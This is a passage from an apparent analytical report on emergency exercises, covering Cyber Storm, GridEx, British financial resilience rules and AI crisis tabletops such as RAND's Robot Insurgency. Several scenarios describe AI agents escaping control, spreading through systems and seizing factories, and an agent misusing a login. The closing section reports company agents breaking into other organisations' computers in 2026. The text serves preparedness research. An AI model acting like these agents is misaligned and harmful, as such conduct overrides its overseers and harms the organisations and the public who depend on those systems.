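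These tests do not check how the company itself responds to an attack. The developer could use the same testers to check this by not telling the staff who watch for misuse about the exercise, then timing how long they take to notice the attack, close the account and find out what the attacker has already learned.

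## How cyber defence and finance use exercises

Governments, electricity companies and banks have repeated the same large exercises for years, so we can ask whether repetition helps. The US government has held Cyber Storm, a national exercise on cyberattacks, roughly every two years since 2006. The North American electricity industry holds GridEx every two years. British financial regulators also require each firm to set a limit on disruption in advance and test itself against that limit.

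### Cyber Storm

The latest Cyber Storm with published findings took place in April 2024. According to the after-action report, CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations took part over three days. They came from 35 federal departments and agencies, more than 100 companies, several states and 11 partner countries. Players joined from their usual workplaces, and the control team ran the exercise from CISA's headquarters in Arlington, Virginia.

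CISA calls Cyber Storm a functional exercise. That fits FEMA's exercise categories better than "full-scale", the label used in HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* (2026), because the players never touch live systems.

In the scenario, an invented group called the NS9 Snakes broke in through badly configured cloud services. Food and agriculture companies suffered most. Food reached shops late, grocers could not process payments, and media reports of the delays confused the public.

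The designers wanted organisations with very different defences to face the same kind of break-in, so they varied how the attackers got in. If an organisation had no suitable program exposed to the internet, its staff received fraudulent emails or visited a website that the attackers had infected. Every organisation then had to deal with an intruder in the cloud. This design follows the compromise described earlier, in which the failure is general, the injects are specific and the cause can change.

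The most specific gaps concerned the cloud providers. Many customers were surprised to learn that their provider could see little of what they stored or ran on its computers, and so could not tell them what the intruder had reached. Most participants had never read their service contracts closely. Several did not know how long the provider would take to restore a locked account or which documents it would ask for.

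CISA had brought in staff from cloud companies to play themselves, and customers asked them far fewer questions than expected. Some customers may not have thought to call. CISA points out that some had not yet discovered that the cloud was involved when the exercise ended, and that others may have been able to manage alone. An observer at each organisation could have told these explanations apart by noting what the players knew and when.

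Other gaps were more basic. Some organisations lost their main means of communication and had no documented backup. Companies that reported the attack to the government heard nothing back, which gave them little reason to report the next one. A state government might have to report one incident separately to several federal departments, depending on which of its agencies the attackers had hit.

Federal officials also disagreed about how serious the attack was. CISA and its partner agencies scored it "High". The Cyber Response Group, which brings federal agencies together under the National Security Council, thought an incident of that size should realistically be "Severe", one level up. Some important agencies had lacked the staff to take part in the scoring. The group recommended creating a special body to coordinate the response, but the three-day exercise ended before the players could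 see it fully at work.

CISA based its findings on observers' notes, questionnaires and debriefs. These methods are good for finding gaps such as a missing phone number, but they do not measure how much faster or slower the response was than in 2022. Many of the recommendations are also addressed to "organizations" or "cloud customers", so no particular person has to carry them out.

A real break-in at a federal agency suggests that the gaps found in exercises also occur in real incidents. Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach* reports that the agency's response plans were outdated and untested, and that the lack of clear procedures delayed help from an outside company.

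### GridEx

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, runs the GridEx exercise through its information-sharing centre, the E-ISAC. The centre writes a core scenario. Local planners then use it to build their own exercises, as ASIS International's *Mass Emergency Planning Exercise Tests Resilience to Coordinated Converged Attacks* (2024) describes. A utility can therefore rehearse the loss of its own substations while its neighbours face the same attack. Executives and government leaders hold a separate tabletop.

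More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023 (American Public Power Association, 2025). SecurityWeek (2025) attributes part of the increase to new ways to participate. The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats (RTO Insider, *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement*, 2026).

In the scenario, several drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. The attacks exposed a legal problem that utilities could not solve through practice. Utility Dive reports that American utilities can watch drones approach but are reluctant to interfere with them in flight, because aviation law treats drones much like other aircraft. Government agencies had also given participants varying guidance on what they could legally use. In its main recommendation on drones, NERC therefore asked the American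 and Canadian governments to identify lawful technology and explain what help they could offer.

The exercise's designers were working from a known threat. Federal law enforcement had warned in 2021 about a crashed drone that someone appeared to have modified to attack energy infrastructure. The designers found a gap in the law. By the time NERC published its report in March 2026, the United States was at war with Iran, which had used drones against American forces, but the designers had not forecast that war.

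### Whether the same gaps return

Exercises repeatedly reveal problems in working with outside organisations. After GridEx VI in 2021, NERC recommended better coordination between electricity and gas companies (*Operational Communication, Collaboration and Coordination Key to Industry Success during an Event*). After GridEx VII in 2023, WaterISAC, the American water industry's information-sharing body, noted that electricity companies had coordinated less with water companies than expected and had struggled to coordinate with outside organisations in general. In 2025 the difficulty was with government guidance on drones.

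Cyber Storm's players also had trouble finding the right person to call at other organisations. The Department of Homeland Security's report on the first Cyber Storm, in 2006, had already listed coordination between agencies and unclear roles among its findings.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that nobody learns anything, partly because "coordination" is so broad a category that almost any exercise will reveal some fault that fits it. The scenario also changes each time. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* web page lists unconventional computing devices in 2018, the core infrastructure of the internet in 2020, and industrial control systems alongside office networks in 2022. The players change too. If a utility that joined GridEx in 2025 cannot find its gas supplier's emergency number, that is not evidence of whether the utilities that played in 2021 have fixed the problem.

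The organisers could find out whether utilities had improved by keeping one part of the exercise the same each time. For example, they could cut off each utility's normal phone lines and time how long it takes to reach its gas supplier, then compare results only for the utilities that took part both times.

Without measurements like this, an exercise can easily count as a success. NERC judged that GridEx V, in 2019, met six of its seven objectives, according to Daily Energy Insider's *NERC argues for greater coordination, review of emergency response plans nationwide*. These included exercising response plans, engaging senior leaders and gathering lessons, which an organiser largely achieves by holding the exercise. GridEx V had 7,000 participants, and NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* gives a figure of more than 15,000 for GridEx VII. That growth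 shows that companies find the exercise worth attending, which is some evidence of its value but not of their readiness.

Some corrections prompted by exercises do last. American utilities now have a programme, which grew out of GridEx III in 2015, for lending one another specialists after a cyberattack. After GridEx VII, the executives who had played the tabletop met again to agree on the recommendations, and the E-ISAC began an action plan. The E-ISAC said that several companies had already started to make changes, according to Daily Energy Insider. This is the organiser's own account, but many exercises don't include a second meeting with the same executives.

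CISA planned Cyber Storm X for the autumn of 2026, with about 2,000 participants. The exercise's report could help show whether organisations act on what they learn, if CISA asks those that took part in 2024 whether they have since read their cloud contracts.

### The first federal exercise on AI security

In June 2024, two months after Cyber Storm IX, CISA held the first US federal tabletop on AI security incidents. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with private companies, led the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from governments and companies discussed how they would share information and work together during a cyber incident involving an AI system. A second tabletop, on an incident in financial services, took place that September at the headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

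CISA used both exercises to write the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which it published in January 2025. The playbook tells companies what information to send CISA about an AI-related incident or vulnerability and explains what CISA will do with it. In principle, this addresses the complaint of Cyber Storm players who reported an attack and heard nothing back. But sharing is voluntary, and companies still have many of their reasons for keeping quiet, such as legal liability and bad publicity.

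A four-hour discussion between specialists can improve how organisations share information, but it reveals little about whether any one of them could stop its own system. The playbook is also about cybersecurity, so it would probably help most in the version of the earlier invented exercise where an intruder steals a login. If the agent had misused the login on its own, the company would have no attacker to describe, and CISA's usual advice on keeping intruders out would be of limited use.

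CISA's AI work has since become harder to follow. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for updating CISA's general incident-response playbooks to cover AI systems. In October 2026 CISA issued a ten-page strategy for the years to 2030. ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026) reports that the strategy commits CISA to assessing and deploying AI, securing new technologies with industry and addressing AI-enabled threats. These aims are broad, and it is unclear whether CISA still maintains the 2025 playbook or intends to hold a third AI tabletop.

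CISA's next tabletop programme is meant to help operators of essential services practise isolating compromised systems and restoring the important ones, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, advised operators to begin by deciding which systems matter most and what minimum level of service they need to survive. In November, after a series of technology failures that included a nationwide halt to flights, he said that no cyberattack was tied to the halt and urged organisations to prepare for every kind of outage (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*).

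### The British limit on disruption

British financial regulators have made this kind of preparation compulsory under rules that took effect in March 2022. Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could meet them. The rules are based on the assumption that disruption will occur, so a bank can't avoid preparing by arguing that a particular cause is unlikely.

An outage at the bank TSB had shown that a computer failure could do serious harm without an attacker. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not access their accounts. Service did not fully return to normal until December. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and the regulators later fined it £48.65 million.

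A firm first lists its "important business services". These are services it provides to people outside the firm, and their disruption could cause customers intolerable harm, threaten the firm itself or damage the financial system. Making payments might count, but running the firm's payroll does not, because it serves the firm's own staff. The firm then identifies the people, technology, buildings and suppliers that each service depends on.

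Next it sets an "impact tolerance" for each service, the greatest disruption it could tolerate. The tolerance must include a length of time and may include other measures, such as the number of customers affected. A bank might decide that customers can go without payments for at most one day. It should normally recover much faster, since the tolerance marks where harm becomes unacceptable. The same limit applies whether the cause is a flood, a theft or a faulty update.

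Finally, the firm tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Regulators accept that some disasters would push any firm beyond its tolerance. But the firm chooses most of its own scenarios, so it could leave out one it would fail by calling it implausible. Outside checks, including the threat-led attacks described in the previous section, help reduce this risk.

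A fixed time limit can also push people to restart too soon. In 2022 the Bank of England asked firms to work through a cyberattack that corrupted payment data. The Bank's own tolerance was that payments should go through by the end of the day they were due. But a firm that restarted before correcting its data could send wrong payments. The Bank concluded that in some circumstances, rushing to meet the deadline could do more damage to the financial system than missing it.

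### Starting from collapse

Reverse stress tests start with a bank's failure and work back to its possible causes. British regulators have required them since 2010, after a financial crisis in which banks failed in ways their ordinary tests had not covered.

Let x be a set of circumstances, L(x) the loss that the bank suffers in those circumstances, and C its capacity, the smallest loss that would ruin it. The circumstances that ruin the bank form the set

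F = {x : L(x) ≥ C}.

The bank then looks for the most plausible member of F, meaning the x with the highest probability p(x).

Suppose an imaginary bank loses its main cloud provider, and that a loss of £600 million would ruin it. The circumstances consist of d, the length of the outage in days, and s, the share of the bank's services that have no working backup. If every service is down, the first day costs £20 million, the second £40 million, the third £60 million and so on, because compensation mounts and customers leave. In millions of pounds, the total is

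L(d, s) = s × 10d(d + 1).

Suppose also that there is a 2% chance each year of an outage lasting at least a day, and a 70% chance each day that it continues into the next. Suppose that the backups fail for all services 10% of the time, for half of them 30% of the time and for a quarter 60% of the time.

| Services with no working backup | Shortest outage that ruins the bank | Loss by then | Yearly chance of an outage at least that long, with these backups failing |
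|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 days | £720 million | 1 in 6,100 |
| Half | 11 days | £660 million | 1 in 5,900 |
| A quarter | 15 days | £600 million | 1 in 12,300 |

The most plausible way for the bank to fail is an 11-day outage in which half the backups work. This is less dramatic than a total loss, and the directors might not have thought to test it. But the chance of exactly this outage in a given year is only about 1 in 20,000, while the chance of the bank failing by any of the routes in the table is about 1 in 2,400, eight times as high. Preparing only for the most plausible route would repeat the mistake of preparing for one detailed story.

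A small change in the estimates would also change which scenario is most plausible. If the chance that every backup fails were 11% instead of 10%, it would be the eight-day total outage. The bank should look at what the ruinous cases have in common, which here is too many services without a backup. If a second provider could always keep three-quarters of the services running, the chance of ruin would fall by about two-thirds, to 1 in 7,400. That calculation doesn't hold if both providers rely on the same login system.

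The result depends on the loss formula more than the probabilities might suggest. If each day cost a constant £20 million, the bank could survive almost 30 days with everything down. The analysis also covers only the circumstances that someone thought to include. An outage that also corrupts the bank's records is not in F, because neither d nor s describes corruption.

Impact tolerances protect a bank's customers, while reverse stress tests deal with the bank's own survival. If the bank tolerates one day of disruption to payments, it breaches that limit at the start of the second day, when it has lost at most £20 million. By then its customers are suffering intolerable harm, but the bank is far from collapse.

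### Exercises for the whole sector

Sector-wide exercises can reveal conflicts between plans that are individually sound. Ten banks could each depend on the same repair company, for example, and otherwise discover this only when they all call it at once. In November 2013, British firms and authorities rehearsed a hostile state's attack on the wholesale financial markets in an exercise called Waking Shark II. The organisers recommended that a single industry body coordinate communications during an incident.

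The Bank of England now runs sector exercises called SIMEX. In November 2018, 29 large firms and market operators spent a day working with the authorities to respond to a simulated cyberattack. The Bank's published lessons were again mostly about coordination and communication. The sector has since practised its joint response in further exercises, including in 2022 and 2024.

The resemblance to Cyber Storm and GridEx arises because a single firm can fix its own backups after an exercise, but no one is responsible for how 29 firms work together. The Bank of England can at least follow up with each firm as its supervisor, whereas CISA has to rely largely on persuasion with private companies.

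### What AI developers could borrow

An AI developer could adopt fixed tolerances now, such as the 60-minute limit for stopping every copy of the agent in the earlier invented exercise. It could publish these limits, keep them the same from year to year and test them against different causes of failure. It could then compare results over time, which Cyber Storm and GridEx do not allow.

Oversight by a regulator would make the results more credible, because a company that sets its own limit can raise it after a bad test. British law offers one possible route. The Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, such as cloud companies, and financial regulators can then require them to test their resilience. In principle, an AI developer could qualify if enough banks depended on its models. But these powers exist to protect financial services, so they would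 cover other dangers from AI only incidentally.

The bank's calculation is harder for AI developers to use because it needs data on losses. Banks have recorded their operational losses for decades, and many pool them anonymously through an industry association, ORX, but they still have few records of the worst cases. AI developers have a much shorter history and no record of a catastrophic loss of control, so any L(x) for such an event would be mostly made up. They can still use the reverse method without numbers, by assuming that an agent has permanently escaped their control and listing the conditions that would have made this possible.

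Nobody has agreed on C either. A bank's ruin has a fairly clear meaning in law and accounting, but a developer could remain profitable while its system harmed millions of people who were not its customers. A limit measured in hours also suits a payment outage better than a theft of model weights, because no one can recover the weights after the first minute. For failures like that, a developer would need to limit what an agent can reach, for example by capping how much data it can send out before somebody has to approve more.

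Banking services are also easier to replace than AI models. If one bank's payment system fails, customers can often use another bank, a card or cash. A hospital that relies on one AI model may be able to switch to a competitor's, but it would have to check that the new model is safe for the same work. If the fault is common to models trained in similar ways, the new model may have it too.

For a bank, an outage is the harm, whereas an AI developer may need to switch its system off to fix the problem, even though customers who depend on it will suffer. The developer therefore needs one limit for how long the system may run after someone decides to stop it, and another for how long customers can manage without it. In the invented exercise, finding out why the agent had misused a login could take weeks. If a hospital can manage without the agent for only four hours, the developer can meet both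 limits only if the hospital has another way of working, which the hospital would also have to rehearse.

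## What exercises on advanced AI have done and found

Most of the published exercises on advanced AI have tested how a government would respond. The largest programme is RAND's "Day After AGI" series. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition. Girven, whose team at RAND runs the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play across all players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

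RAND made the exercise easy to repeat. It takes two hours, and the players need no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players and they discuss what the United States should do. In the second, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and the players reconsider their first decisions. In some runs they also discuss what the government could have done beforehand, which resembles a pre-mortem.

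RAND writes both turns in advance, so the second crisis happens regardless of what the players recommend in the first. Nobody adjudicates whether an action succeeds, which avoids the biases of doing so, but the players never find out whether their plan would have worked. Notetakers record the questions the discussion depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the playbooks they wanted written.

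### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency is the scenario closest to a loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that RAND held over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts services across the country. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but cannot tell who is responsible. The players must still advise the president, and their options include military action and shutting down digital systems.

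In the second turn, a week later, the government confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. Nobody controls them or knows their goals, and they do not communicate.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured | What they wanted from China |
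|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to block Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, since China is the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | To join it |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly so that the agent cannot spread | Rapid cooperation |

These responses are incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking China to help contain an AI agent. Players in all four runs therefore wanted the government to get better at identifying who is behind an AI-enabled attack.

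Better attribution would help, but officials might still have to act before they were certain. Suppose that confronting China when it is innocent does harm W, and that failing to confront it when it is guilty does harm M. If p is the probability that China did it, confrontation is the better choice only if

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W / (W + M).

If a mistaken confrontation would be nine times as harmful as a missed one, officials should be more than 90% sure that confrontation is warranted before they start. Before the second turn, a facilitator could ask each player to write down their estimates of that probability and of the ratio of the two harms. The answers would show whether players disagreed about the evidence or the relative harms, which can be hard to tell apart in discussion.

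The players also looked for no-regret actions and named three:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military systems such as command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

The first and third are mostly measures to take before a crisis, since a power company can't rebuild its defences in the week between the two turns. Isolating data centres is a real emergency response, but calling it "no-regret" somewhat overstates the case, because hospitals and banks may depend on the same data centre. Isolation may do more good than harm under all three explanations, but the players had no figures for the harm. They did ask for estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society.

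In every run, the players wanted to shut down infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack, but they doubted the government could. Companies own most of the machines, many of which may come from abroad, and the players did not know which ones were vulnerable. Some players suggested building a physical shutdown switch into each machine, in case the attacker controlled its software. In two runs, the players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

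All four groups wanted to attack the AI agents once they knew the agents were responsible. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They did not know which would work. Two groups also discussed whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but could not agree. Some thought the threat justified it, and others pointed out that vigilantes might destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery.

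All four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks needed for this, so the other three groups' plans might have failed at the outset.

The four groups were quite different. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the published breakdown of players. All 11 players in the fourth run came from government. In the third run, nine of the 12 were junior analysts, and none had been a senior decision-maker. It is encouraging that such different groups raised many of the same needs, but most of these "cabinet members" were researchers, and a real cabinet might have chosen differently.

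Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI agents had already spread so far. This is weak evidence about a real incident, because RAND chose how far the agents had spread. The scenario also opens with 26 people dead, so players didn't have to decide when a small incident becomes an emergency.

### Other crises with the same format

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which nothing has failed yet. American intelligence first reports that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

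As in Robot Insurgency, the players' advice depended on an uncertain judgement, in this case whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who mainly feared falling behind wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Others mainly feared the technology and were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. The players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they meant different things by "AGI".

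Faster analysis would probably help the players in Two Moonshots less than it would help players trying to find out who launched a cyberattack. Investigators may eventually identify the attacker, but no investigation during a crisis could establish whether AGI gives its first owner a permanent lead.

Viral Uplift has been run more times than the other RAND scenarios described here. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone uses AI to create a virus, which escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The players debated whether AI had fundamentally changed biological threats or only made existing ones worse, and whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. Their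 highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

That priority shows the limits of general preparation. Almost any crisis response includes detection, but a laboratory that tests sewage for viruses can't detect an AI agent copying itself between servers. A government that prepared only for "AI incidents" might lack the equipment it most needed in this scenario.

The crisis in Societal Warfare develops more slowly. China runs an online influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI taking jobs and their fears about its safety, and later escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, academics, RAND researchers and law students. They struggled to tell protest from foreign influence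 in time to act. They thought the campaign worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because its messages were convincing. State and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

RAND used much the same format in Europe, this time with serving officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe organised them with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members after criminals had used a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks.

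In the story, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. The officials had no independent way to judge the model's risks and had to rely on the company's assessment. They spent time arguing about whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance.

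The second turn introduced a rival model that was just as capable but had few safeguards. Its developer had released the weights, so anyone could run a copy. The government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT, and any plan that relied on phoning one company no longer worked. This was a good test of the response and taught the officials more than doubling the size of the disaster would have, because it kept the harm the same but removed the means of stopping it.

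### Which needs recur

Something players ask for in several different crises is a better candidate for early investment than something they ask for in only one. The table marks the needs that appear prominently in the published findings or recommendations, so players may still have mentioned a need where the table has a blank.

| Need | Two Moonshots | Robot Insurgency | Viral Uplift | Societal Warfare | European exercises |
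|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government's own ability to assess AI systems or follow their development | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Working arrangements with AI companies | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Fast attribution | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Faster cooperation with other countries | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Better protected infrastructure | | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Biological surveillance | | | ✓ | | |

The first two needs recur most often because AI companies employ much of the relevant talent and know most about their own models. Officials therefore have to either trust the companies or develop enough expertise to check what they say. Players in Robot Insurgency could not decide whether the government should build its own team or borrow one from the companies. Borrowing is quicker, but it works badly if the experts come from the company that made the model under suspicion.

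The format encourages some of this agreement. RAND's notetakers look for missing capabilities and playbooks, so every run produces a list of things the government should acquire. A group that thought the existing arrangements were adequate would give them little to write down. The players also did not have to pay for anything. Giving them a fixed budget and the prices of ten capabilities would show which needs they would put first.

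Girven wrote that RAND would eventually combine its findings across scenarios. The four American reports described here cover only 27 of the programme's runs, which now number in the hundreds, so a fuller analysis could lead to different conclusions.

### What four runs out of four can prove

Several themes came up in all four runs of Robot Insurgency, which sounds like strong evidence that they would come up again. The calculation for a red team's failed attacks also works here, with appearances in place of failures. Let q be the share of all similar runs in which a theme would appear. If the runs are independent, the one-sided 95% lower bound on q is

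q = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47.

Four runs out of four are therefore compatible with a theme that would appear in only about half of all such exercises.

| Independent runs, theme present in all of them | 95% lower bound on how often it would recur |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 7 | 65% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 43 | 93% |
| 59 | 95% |

Themes that appeared only once are even harder to interpret. One of the four groups raised the idea that the AI agents would have compromised the telecommunications networks. The two-sided 95% interval for the share of groups that would raise it runs from about 1% to 81%, so it could be an oddity or something that most groups would think of.

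A theme can also come up in every run even if most players don't hold the opinion behind it. Suppose 20% of people hold an opinion and always mention it, and each run has 12 players. The chance that at least one player mentions it is 1 − 0.8^12, or 93%, in a single run and about 75% in all four. Smith and colleagues are careful about this in places, writing, for example, that at least some players in each run wanted to use AI for cyber defence.

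The runs are not independent either. Each group received nearly the same briefing and chose from similar courses of action, and RAND found some players through recommendations from others. If ρ is the correlation between runs, n runs are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four runs are worth 1.6, and the lower bound falls from 47% to about 15%. Even a thousand runs would be worth no more than two. The 0.5 is only illustrative, but it explains why repeating one script soon stops adding much. A different scenario, or the same one with a different organiser, would tell us more.

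Some themes were almost certain to come up because they were in the script. The first turn directed the players' attention to attribution, preventing further attacks and shutting systems down, and all four groups discussed them. Cooperation with China is more informative because it was not on the script's list of decisions. RAND also made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion, using what it had learned from earlier groups. This is sensible for that purpose, but it makes the later runs weaker confirmation of the earlier ones.

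Counting themes also requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. For example, Shamir and colleagues say that six issues dominated the European discussions but list seven.

None of this matters very much for finding gaps. If even one group mentions compromised networks, that is reason enough to check whether the White House has another way to reach AI companies and foreign governments, and the answer doesn't depend on how many groups thought of it. A more useful question for RAND is whether another run would turn up anything new. A simple method from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates this by dividing the number of items seen exactly once by the total number of sightings. If notetakers recorded 40 themes across four runs, counting repeats, and six of these appeared in only one run, about 15% of the themes in a fifth run would be new.

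Repeating the exercise would be most valuable if RAND deliberately changed one thing. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players the ability to attribute the attack quickly, or a country that has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Suppose fast attribution raised the share of groups that chose to cooperate with China from 50% to 90%. RAND would need about 20 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many runs would be impractical for a three-day national exercise, but 40 two-hour runs are well within what RAND has already done.

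### Games that leave the story to the players

*Intelligence Rising* gives players much more influence over events. Its four teams represent governments and AI companies. They advance along a technology track, which sets out how AI develops during the game, and can act publicly or in secret. Secrecy makes it hard for teams to trust each other, because a team that signs an agreement to slow down may still be working on the technology it promised to leave alone.

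Gruetzemacher and colleagues found several recurring patterns across 43 games. Races between the teams made the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty making them robust. Companies' interests conflicted with those of their governments, cybersecurity became critical, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the direction of a game.

RAND's format could not have produced some of these findings, because nobody in a Principals Committee exercise plays the other side. A group can recommend a back channel to China without finding out whether China would use it. In *Intelligence Rising*, another team has to accept any agreement and can then cheat on it.

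The patterns still depend partly on the rules. Players will often race when the game is about a race, and they will have reason to distrust one another if they can act in secret. To find out whether secrecy undermines agreements, the organisers would need to run some games in which teams can inspect one another's work, and compare the results with those of games in which they can't.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. They designed, ran and analysed the game themselves, so no independent person decided which patterns counted. Written forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the analysis relies on the facilitators' memories. Many of the players also came from connected circles, and people who know one another may share assumptions about how AI will develop, so the games are not 43 independent pieces of evidence.

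The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, runs an exercise that starts much later in a scenario. Players begin amid rapid AI progress and decide what the main actors do next. *AI 2027* itself has two endings, one where the race continues and one where it slows down. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", whereas Girven describes RAND's goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

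A detailed opening saves time because the players can argue about a particular decision straight away. But the designers have then assumed an answer to one of the largest disagreements about AI, whether progress will be that fast. As in an assumed-breach test, the results apply only if the starting situation arises. If it has a 10% chance of occurring, and 60% of games that start there end in disaster, the chance of disaster by that route is only 6%, even if the players behave exactly as real leaders would.

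Canadian officials considered a wider range of futures in a full-day scenario exercise in the spring of 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary. It still recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most challenging scenarios, because these are becoming more plausible, could arrive soon and would threaten security on a large scale.

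A day of discussing scenarios can show which ones a government has no response to. It is poor evidence that the scenarios are becoming more plausible, because people tend to find a story more likely once they have gone through it in detail. That claim needs evidence about AI itself.

In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran an exercise with members of two House of Representatives committees about a crisis that began in the summer of 2027. A bipartisan group played the US government, and an AI agent played the Chinese government. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the developers trained the agent, also called Red Kraken, on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

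Unlike most of the other exercises, this one reached people who write laws. Its weak point is the opponent, because an agent trained on past operations will probably be best at repeating them. Earlier comparisons also give little reason to trust language models to predict what people will do in a crisis. Red Kraken could surprise the players and expose gaps in American defences without reliably predicting what Beijing would do.

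### Between a failure mode and a detailed story

None of these exercises tests a completely general failure, because players need some facts to respond to. The exercises differ in how much their designers decide beforehand.

| Exercise | What the designers fix | What they leave open | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, first turn | An attack on machines and infrastructure | Who did it | Closest to a general failure mode |
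| Robot Insurgency, second turn | AI agents did it | What the agents want | In the middle |
| European exercises | Criminals misuse one model, then a rival model appears | When it becomes a national crisis | In the middle |
| Viral Uplift | An accidental release and a race for similar weapons | Whether to focus on models or on people | Fairly detailed |
| Societal Warfare | China's campaign and its later attacks | How players recognise it and respond | Detailed |
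| Two Moonshots | A Chinese programme and an American company's claim | Whether the technical claims are true | Detailed, but not a failure |
| *Intelligence Rising* | The teams, rules and technology track | Almost all of the events | Open at the start, detailed by the end |
| AI Futures exercise | A story of rapid progress up to the opening | How it continues | Detailed at the start |
| Canadian exercise | A range of possible futures | Which of them occurs | Several scenarios side by side |
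| Red Kraken | The opponent and the date | The opponent's moves | Fairly detailed |

Of these exercises, the first turn of Robot Insurgency is closest to the design recommended earlier, with specific injects and an unknown cause. The second turn partly undermines this because the culprit is the same in every run, so players who have heard about the exercise or read the report will know in the first turn not to blame China.

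RAND could fix this fairly easily by writing alternative endings, as in the invented exercise on the maintenance agent, and choosing the culprit at random after the first turn. The facilitator could then ask the group which of its first recommendations it wanted to reverse. A group that had moved ships towards Taiwan would face a very different situation from one that had isolated a few data centres.

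## What AI developers and governments rehearse, and what 2026 tested

AI companies would have to carry out many of the emergency measures that players recommended in RAND's exercises, such as stopping the agents behind an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly promised to practise for emergencies, but left the promise out of later versions of their safety policies. In 2026 their agents broke into other organisations' computers, which tested some of the same responses without warning.

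### What the companies promised

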